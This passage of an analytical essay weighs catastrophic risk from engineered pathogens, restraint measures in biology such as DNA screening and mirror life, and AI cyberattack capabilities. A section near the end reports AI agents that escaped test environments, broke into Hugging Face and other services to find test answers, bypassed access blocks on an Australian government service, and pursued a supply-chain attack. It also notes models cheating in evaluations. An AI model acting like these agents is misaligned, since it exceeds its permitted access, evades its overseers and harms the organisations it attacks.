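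Ord's argument about spreading access is closer to the falling-cost argument. He asks what happens when so many people can create a global pandemic that they include a group like Aum. Thorstad replies that Ord raises this question without giving an argument. He says Ord needs to show that biotechnology will soon give such people the means to end civilization, and that evidence they exist is not enough. Thorstad also disputes that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. His objections mainly concern the formula's chance of success, with success defined as extinction.

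A commenter on his post objected that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023. Even if that were certain, the commenter argued, there could be no empirical evidence for it yet. This is a fair reply to the claim that the risk is negligible, but it does not justify an estimate of 1 in 30. Forecasters also disagree about the size of the risk. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarizes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe and extinction than specialists did.

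A rough check favors Thorstad. Ord's estimate, spread over eighty years, is a hazard rate of about 0.0004 per year. If human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people happen at a rate of 0.003 per year, as the surveys suggest, about one in seven would have to destroy humanity's future for Ord's estimate to hold. That looks much too high, given that Covid-19 killed millions of people and did not come close to destroying humanity's future. The share could be lower if such epidemics become much more frequent later in the century, as Ord expects.

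Even if Ord is right, engineered pathogens alone may not justify hurrying. In the earlier example, waiting ten years to build protective AI reduced transition risk by 0.02. At 0.0004 per year, the wait would add only 0.004 of risk from pathogens. The comparison would change if most of the risk Ord estimates fell within the next ten years instead of being spread over the century, because waiting could then add more than 0.03.

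## Restraint in biology: research pauses, DNA order screening and mirror life

Waiting for protective AI is less dangerous if something else can reduce the risk from engineered pathogens in the meantime. Since the 1970s, biologists and governments have tried several kinds of restraint, each of which limits one line of work and leaves most of biology alone.

| Measure | What it limits | Who enforces it | Main gap |
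| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar pause, 1974–75 | Some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | Scientists themselves | No penalties |
| Gain-of-function policies, since 2014 | Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous | US funding agencies | Private and foreign money |
| DNA order screening, with US guidance since 2010 | Sales of dangerous sequences | Suppliers, soon backed by US funding rules | Suppliers that don't screen |
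| Mirror life warning, since 2024 | Creation of mirror-image organisms | Scientists and funders | No international ban |

Nobody can name a catastrophe that any of these measures prevented. That is little evidence for or against them, because an accident or attack that never happens leaves no record. It is easier to see the burdens each measure imposed and whom it failed to cover.

### The Asilomar pause

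In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some of them worried that this technique, recombinant DNA, could give a common gut bacterium genes from a tumor virus or resistance to antibiotics. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at MIT. That July they published a letter in *Science* asking their colleagues to hold off on such experiments until an international meeting could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

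The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* explains that the pause applied only to the experiments Berg's group considered most dangerous. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

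No government enforced the pause. It probably held because few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for restraint were among those who would otherwise have done them. The meeting was less harmonious than its reputation suggests. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides and that the participants didn't start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability.

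The pause did not hold the field back much. By 1978 bacteria with a human gene were making insulin, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. The NIH loosened its rules as the experiments proved safer than people had feared, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit would loosen as a regulator learned more. Because the experiments were safer than feared, Asilomar is also better evidence that scientists can pause their research than that the pause saved anyone.

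### Federal money for dangerous experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch, usually to learn what might evolve naturally. In 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for such experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, points out that fear of a laboratory accident was mainstream then, before arguments about the origin of Covid-19 polarized the subject.

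The pause covered some useful work, and the NIH soon exempted several projects, including attempts to infect mice with MERS so that researchers could test treatments. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

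The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects, helping it resist treatment, and rebuilding an extinct one. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet these criteria. A new independent body reviews borderline cases and can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said did not meet them. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

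These penalties are heavier than anything at Asilomar, but they depend on federal money. A private company funded the Canadian team that rebuilt horsepox, so this ban would not have stopped that work. Universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind each year, but the government acknowledges that stopping it requires new legislation. The policy also generally permits work done only on a computer, such as designing a new pathogen.

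Enforcement also depends on judgment. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House promised to discourage the "subjective interpretation" that it said researchers had used to evade earlier rules. But the 2026 policy replaces a list of agents and experiments with a definition based on risk, which people will also have to interpret. A definition can cover a danger that nobody thought to list, but people will argue more about what it covers.

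The delay could also hold up harmless projects, because the 2025 order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. They have until mid-January 2027, so the wait could be about twenty months.

### Screening DNA orders

Most biologists order synthetic DNA from companies, which can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening puts the burden on a fairly small number of suppliers and leaves most researchers alone, so it is one of the least intrusive controls in biology.

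American guidance on screening began in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers could buy DNA only from suppliers that followed it. The May 2025 executive order required officials to replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House that it was still unclear whether a new one existed. The order, which also froze some laboratory work for longer than planned, therefore left the country without settled rules for selling DNA.

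The US government finally issued a national screening policy on November 5, 2026. Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes reactions collected by *Science* magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but noted that it exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) and buyers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, or other ways of altering a pathogen. The agency in charge also has little time and no assured budget.

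Tests suggest that voluntary screening has had gaps. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them. A Microsoft-led team reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed the corresponding DNA. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Better software can recognize more disguised sequences, but it helps only if suppliers use it and act on its warnings.

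In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the 2030 goals of their biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio. The fund wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who picks a supplier at random for each order gets any one order through 28% of the time. If the plan needs five such orders, all five get through only about 0.2% of the time. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can get all five through by ordering only from them.

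That is also the main argument for a law that covers everyone. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, joined by Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill to make screening mandatory. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill includes audits, a system for detecting orders split among suppliers, and fines of up to $750,000. In June the heads of major AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to act that session. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the November policy is workable for federally funded science but that only Congress can close the gap.

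A national law would not cover every foreign supplier. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad, because companies that want American customers would have to follow them. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins also finds that the industry supports mandatory screening, which makes sense if companies that already screen have to compete with others that avoid the expense.

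No public evidence links a blocked order to a planned attack. The best available guess at screening's benefit comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who expected mandatory screening and AI safeguards together to cut yearly risk by about two-thirds. It is unclear how much of that cut would come from screening alone.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each: its DNA is right-handed, and its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

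In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues urged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody ever create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 signatories had once hoped to create them. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it. It could still grow on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

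They doubted that any safeguard would be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, and somebody could fairly easily engineer it to do so. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across the whole living world.

Chemists raised the danger of mirror life in 1992, when a team made the first mirror-image protein. But the roughly 30 biologists and ethicists who met for the US National Science Foundation in 2019 were excited by mirror bacteria and recommended funding early work. John Glass, who was there, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. Around the same time, the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying Esvelt to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria. In 2022 he took his worries to the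 microbiologist David Relman, hoping to learn that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none of them could reassure him.

Since the warning, several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they won't pay for work toward mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. An American and a Chinese arms control group jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms, according to the biosecurity newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). In February 2026, *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no major scientific body had yet imposed a moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 went further by classing the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal money. There is still no treaty, and private funding remains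 legal in the United States.

Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, says that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. But Ireland cites computer simulations that suggest few existing antibiotics would work. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity. Researchers can settle part of this dispute without building an organism, by studying how the immune system and antibiotics affect mirror molecules.

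Another complaint is about who funded the warnings. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes how governments paid for early mirror biology, while much of the money for the warnings came from philanthropies already interested in existential risk. This is a reason to want independent experiments, but it doesn't show that the biology is wrong. Several of the scientists who signed the warning also gave up their own research goals, which they had no obvious reason to do unless they believed the warning.

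### Why mirror life is the easier case

Restraint on mirror life has three advantages that it lacks in almost every other field. First, few groups had been trying to make mirror bacteria, and the signatories knew of none still doing so. Second, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that success may be 10 to 30 years away, so nobody has a product to defend or a factory to close. Third, little benefit is lost, because although mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the signatories, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse.

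Because the benefit is small, people don't have to agree about the danger to support a ban. Even someone who thinks the warning has only a 1% chance of being right can support one. Mirror bacteria also won't arise naturally if people don't create them. In the terms of the growth model, the danger is almost entirely transition risk, because a world without mirror bacteria accumulates no risk from them over time.

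The case for restraint is harder to make for earlier stages of the research. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would allow work on individual mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. The mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that builds proteins in cells, falls between these two categories. Adamala considers it a natural stopping point because the steps after it would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks a mirror ribosome could produce useful drugs more efficiently and is still far from a living organism.

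Both may be right, in which case the safer line has a real downside. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that workshop participants disagreed about how readily a mirror ribosome would lead to mirror life, and that one thought it too early to choose risk-reduction measures. Oehm argues against drawing the line just before the final step, because even a small violation would then put the world in danger.

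### When the dangerous work is also the defense

In gain-of-function research, the same experiment is often both dangerous and useful. For example, scientists who want to know whether a bird flu virus could start spreading between people can alter it in the laboratory until it spreads between mammals, then tell public health agencies which mutations to look for. Defenders of such studies have long argued that they explain how pathogens evolve, guide vaccine development and help researchers prepare for future threats (Infection Control Today, 2026). The same article quotes a critic of the new policy who asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

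Opponents reply that an accident could cause the pandemic that the work is supposed to prevent, and that an attacker can learn what to build from the published results. The mutations that work in a laboratory may also differ from those that appear in nature. Scientists can learn much of what they need from weakened viruses, single proteins or samples from infected animals. Defenders answer that such substitutes can fail to show how a whole virus behaves in a living body.

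The disagreement is largely about numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a research program has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that natural pandemics of the same size occur once every fifty years, an average of 200,000 deaths a year. On average, the program prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces deaths from natural pandemics by more than 0.5%. A few experiments on one virus could easily fail to achieve even that. If the chance of an accident were one in 1,000, the program would have to reduce those deaths by more than 5%.

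A funding ban also has a drawback here that it doesn't have for mirror life, because natural pandemics will continue during a pause. The 2026 policy is meant to reduce this drawback by allowing work on vaccines and treatments and by letting officials request a faster review in emergencies. Its success will depend on how reviewers treat projects whose defensive value is real but uncertain.

### Speeding up the defenses

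Much of the defense against pandemics requires no dangerous experiments, which makes biology a good place to try differential technological development. Governments can restrict a few lines of research while putting more money into vaccines, monitoring and clean indoor air. Gronvall takes roughly this view of the screening policy. She considers it necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

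Monitoring for new diseases lets a response begin earlier. If cases double every five days, detecting a disease twenty days sooner means a sixteenth as many people have caught it when the response begins. Many tests target particular known diseases, so they might miss an engineered one. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, opened its first call for proposals on "pathogen-agnostic" detection in 2026, according to GCBR Organization Updates. A pathogen-agnostic system might read all the genetic material in a sample and flag anything unusual that is spreading.

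Cleaning indoor air can prevent infections before anyone has detected an outbreak. Filters remove airborne germs whatever their genes. Far-UVC lamps kill them with a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates human skin, though researchers are still studying its long-term effects and the chemicals it creates in indoor air. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 2.5 others. If clean air prevents 40% of infections, and masks and vaccines prevent 40% of the rest, each person infects only 0.9 others and the epidemic shrinks, which neither reduction would achieve alone. Clean air does nothing against diseases that spread by food or insects, and it requires installing and maintaining equipment in a very large number of buildings.

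These defenses and DNA screening reduce different factors in the hazard-rate formula, so their effects multiply. If screening halves the number of people able to carry out an attack and better defenses halve the chance that an attack succeeds, the hazard rate falls by three-quarters.

Mirror life is the exception because the defenses against it might not be good enough. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reports a possible way to detect it, but detection would be of limited use if nobody could stop the spread. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) therefore put prevention first and treat countermeasures as a limited backup. They also urge the United States to involve China early and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects a rival of pursuing it.

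### Would it be better to speed up everything?

This weakens the case for general acceleration, at least in biology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result covers only balanced acceleration, but people there can speed up some technologies and hold back others, including some that offer almost no benefit.

If a restraint takes a fixed time to arrange, speeding up research in general could also make it come too late. Suppose mirror bacteria are twenty years away at today's pace and an effective international ban takes fifteen years to negotiate. The ban would be in place five years before anyone could make the bacteria. If all of biology moved twice as fast but diplomacy didn't, the bacteria would be possible in ten years, five years before the ban.

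One objection to restraint is that defenses often come from research that nobody planned as defense. Cheap DNA sequencing, for example, came from general progress in biology and now makes it easier to look for unknown pathogens in wastewater. A government that tries to speed up only protective technologies may therefore choose badly. This is a reason to keep the restricted areas small, as the limits on mirror life do. It would be a much stronger objection to a pause in all of biology.

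A technology is also harder to restrain after it becomes cheap. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, quoted by BBC Science Focus, warned that continued progress could make mirror life less costly and complex to create, "increasing the range of actors" who might try. This is step 1 of the falling-cost argument, applied to an organism that doesn't exist yet. To keep the cost high, Adamala and colleagues want controls that leave several difficult, expensive and slow steps for anyone trying to create mirror life. They also want governments to review those controls as science opens new routes.

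## Cyberattacks by AI agents: cheaper attack and cheaper defence

The cost of a cyberattack is easier to estimate than the cost of a biological attack, which is mostly guesswork. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools) can do the whole job of breaking into a computer network, and its computing costs are easy to add up. Those costs fell sharply in 2026. The same models also help defenders find and fix security flaws, so cyberattacks are the best test so far of whether cheap AI helps attackers or defenders more.

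### Three simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, by an Anthropic model in April 2026. That model couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial machinery. A newer version of it did so by May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

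AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network that follows many standard security practices. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find in the earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke in anyway, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

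| Range | First success reported | Model | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the cost fell by about 60%. Greater reliability also lowers the cost of each success, because an attacker whose model succeeds three times in ten pays for more than three attempts per success on average.

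The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public version. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. But the models had no internet access, and AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do.

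AI agents have been less successful against real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and the next two models beat that trend. The newest figures are rough because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models complete nearly all of them.

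At $168 per attempt, a million dollars would buy almost 6,000 attempts. That strongly supports step 1 of the falling-cost argument if the harm is a break-in, but a break-in is much less serious than mass harm. To kill many people, an attacker would have to disable something like a power grid or a water supply and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. Most cyberattacks resemble the city-sized bombs in Bostrom's account more than the germ, because devastating civilization would take a great many of them. The gap between break-ins and mass harm may be narrowing, though. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

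### A known attack with a known remedy

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records that Eric Lu factored a 260-digit challenge number on September 3, 2026, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020.

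Factoring Lu's number takes about 2.6 times as much computation as factoring the previous record number, by a standard formula. This kind of attack is old, and it can factor larger numbers as computing gets cheaper.

The remedy is a longer key. *New RSA number factored* puts a key the size of Lu's number at 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about 2^74 steps. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit key, a common choice today, has about 110 bits of security. Breaking it would take about 70 billion times as much work, while its owner's computations would be only slightly slower. Few defenses favor the defender this much. A longer key would fail against a much faster factoring method or a large quantum computer, and it doesn't help old equipment whose owners never replace short keys, such as the 1,024-bit ones that security standards have long advised against.

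### Agents that broke into real systems

Some agents have attacked organizations that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models, including an unreleased one without the usual safety filters, when an agent escaped from the test environment. According to The Record, the agent had identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of answers to the test, and it broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face initially reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agent also entered accounts on four other services.

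OpenAI (2026) brought in outside firms to check its account of the breach. In its technical report, summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledges that it missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The models' aim, insofar as they had one, was ordinary cheating, which AISI also found in all of its own cyber evaluations.

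A month before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, it reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered nonpublic areas of Australia's Medicare statistics service.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. During a routine evaluation at AISI, the government's testing body, agents also took sustained action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

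Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Australian one is known to have caused serious harm. Both still matter for the falling-cost argument, because the hazard-rate formula counts people who are able and willing to attack, and nobody was willing to attack in these cases. The breaches are closer to laboratory accidents than to deliberate attacks. This danger comes from the AI itself, so developing more capable AI sooner also brings the danger sooner, which is partly why the breaches prompted calls to slow development.

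Criminals have been slower to take advantage of the new models than many officials feared. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of November 3, British experts had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, so the increase seems to come from doing familiar attacks faster and more often. The original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy has yet to appear in the NCSC's account of real attacks.

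### Could defenders cover every weakness?

The AI researcher Richard Socher argues in *AI Safety Paradox* that superintelligence would favor defenders over attackers. He is disputing the common assumption that cheap intelligence favors attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to protect all of them.

Socher assumes that any system has a large but finite number of weaknesses, N. If defenders have a budget B and pay c to deal with each weakness, they can cover B/c of them. He argues that as AI gets cheaper, c falls until B/c reaches N. Attackers benefit from the lower price too, but by then they have no weaknesses left to exploit. Socher adds that defenders usually have more money, since people will spend more to save humanity from a virus than to create one.

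Suppose a system has a million weaknesses, defenders have $100 million and attackers have $1 million. Both sides pay the same price per weakness, and attackers choose at random which ones to try.

| Price per weakness | Share defenders cover | Weaknesses attackers try | Still open when they try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 900 |
| $200 | 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| $110 | 91% | 9,091 | 826 |
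| $100 | 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

Socher's conclusion holds at the bottom of the table, but successful attacks rise before they fall. As the price drops from $1,000 to $200, the number of successful attacks nearly triples, because attackers can try five times as many weaknesses and half are still open. Successes don't fall below their starting level until defenders have covered about nine-tenths of the system. This is the same rise and fall as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, and it favors faster AI development for the same reason, but only if the assumptions hold.

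HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions an optimistic view from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that AI could eventually end the era of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's makers know about them. A program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, but companies keep adding code, and each addition can bring new ones. Defenders therefore need to keep removing flaws faster than programmers create them. AI may help with this too, if it checks code before release.

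The budget assumption is weaker. Society may spend more on defense than criminals spend on attack, but nobody allocates that money as a single budget. A bank can afford excellent security while the volunteer who maintains software the bank uses has almost no money for it. Attackers can spend their whole budget on the poorest target. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

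Socher concedes that the argument fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders cannot. That may be happening now. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues in a blog post covered by Martin that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders suffer more from an agent's mistakes. A hospital has to cancel operations if its defensive agent crashes its network, whereas an attacker whose agent does the same can move to another target.

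Socher thinks open-source AI makes the good outcome more likely, because defenders who have the same model as attackers can predict what attackers will try. Open-weight models give small organizations tools they could not otherwise afford. But they also give attackers a model that no company can monitor, and they match the abilities of the best closed models a few months later.

Zero Energy doesn't settle the question, because its designers followed good practice but did not first use an Astra model to find flaws in the network and then repair them. A range where both sides have the same model and enough time to use it would test Socher's claim much better.

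### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

The price c in Socher's argument covers both finding a weakness and fixing it, but AI has made finding much cheaper than fixing. If each repair in the example still takes $150 of human work, defenders can never fix more than two-thirds of the weaknesses, however cheap finding them becomes. Attackers who pay $10 per weakness could then try 100,000 and find about 33,000 unfixed.

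The best data come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

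Part of the gap was due to timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But some maintainers were overloaded and asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and somebody first had to confirm that it was real. Outside firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious.

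Progress on fixes was still slow after almost five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings. About 10% of them had reached Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. By either count, fewer than 2% of the findings had a confirmed fix, though many of the rest may be duplicates, false alarms or harmless bugs. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a fantastic PR move and complains that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

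Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic reports that in three weeks its customers used a public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly without coordinating with outside volunteers. The time a patch takes therefore depends heavily on who owns the software, and better AI doesn't change who owns it.

If defenders find flaws faster, users have to install repairs faster too, or the number of known flaws still open will grow. Suppose defenders find 100 serious flaws a month and users install the repairs three months later. Then 300 known flaws are open at any time. If defenders start finding 1,000 a month, the delay has to shrink to nine days to keep the number at 300. The flaws existed before defenders found them, and attackers with similar models can find them too. But publishing a repair puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger, because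 attackers can study the repair to work out what it fixed.

After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised IT teams to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That is realistic for a browser that updates itself, but a patch for a hospital scanner or factory controller may need testing first, and stopping the machine is expensive.

Some systems have nobody to install security patches. The manufacturer may have gone bankrupt, or the owner may not know that the device is still connected. If 5% of a million devices have nobody to patch them, 50,000 stay vulnerable even if AI writes perfect patches for free. Cheaper attacks make this neglect more dangerous, because finding forgotten machines used to cost more than most of them were worth to a criminal. The remedies are mostly old ones, such as disconnecting equipment that doesn't need the internet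 and putting the rest behind a firewall that somebody maintains.

### Early access for defenders

A developer can give defenders a head start by withholding a powerful model from the public while selected organizations use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Project Glasswing began this way in April 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI keeps a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users, whom it monitors. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is also testing frontier models in its own cyber defense.

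A head start helps defenders more the longer it lasts and the faster they can repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws and defenders can repair 1,000 a month. If attackers get a similar model after five months, half the flaws are still open. Defenders could repair all of them in time with twice the head start or twice the repair rate.

Developing the model a year earlier would not lengthen defenders' head start, because attackers would probably get their version earlier too. Earlier development would help if the model also sped up repairs, or if it reached defenders before a rival developer released something similar without safeguards. Early access is a mild form of restraint, since it works by delaying general release. It is also a good example of differential technological development.

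There is decent evidence that early access to new AI models makes software safer. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier. Claude Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let attackers set up convincing copies of bank websites. The library's maintainers have since fixed it.

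It is harder to show that early access has prevented attacks, because nobody has a comparison group of similar companies without it. The pattern of attacks since September is also discouraging. If criminals mainly exploit old weaknesses that already have fixes, a program that finds new ones does little to stop them. Early access should matter more once ordinary attackers can do the kind of research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

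Choosing partners creates another problem. Helping the makers of widely used software protects everyone who installs their updates, so a program with few partners can reach billions of people. But it doesn't help a small town's water company configure its network. Admitting more organizations protects more of them, but it also makes it more likely that somebody misuses the access or lets it leak.

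### People cannot be patched

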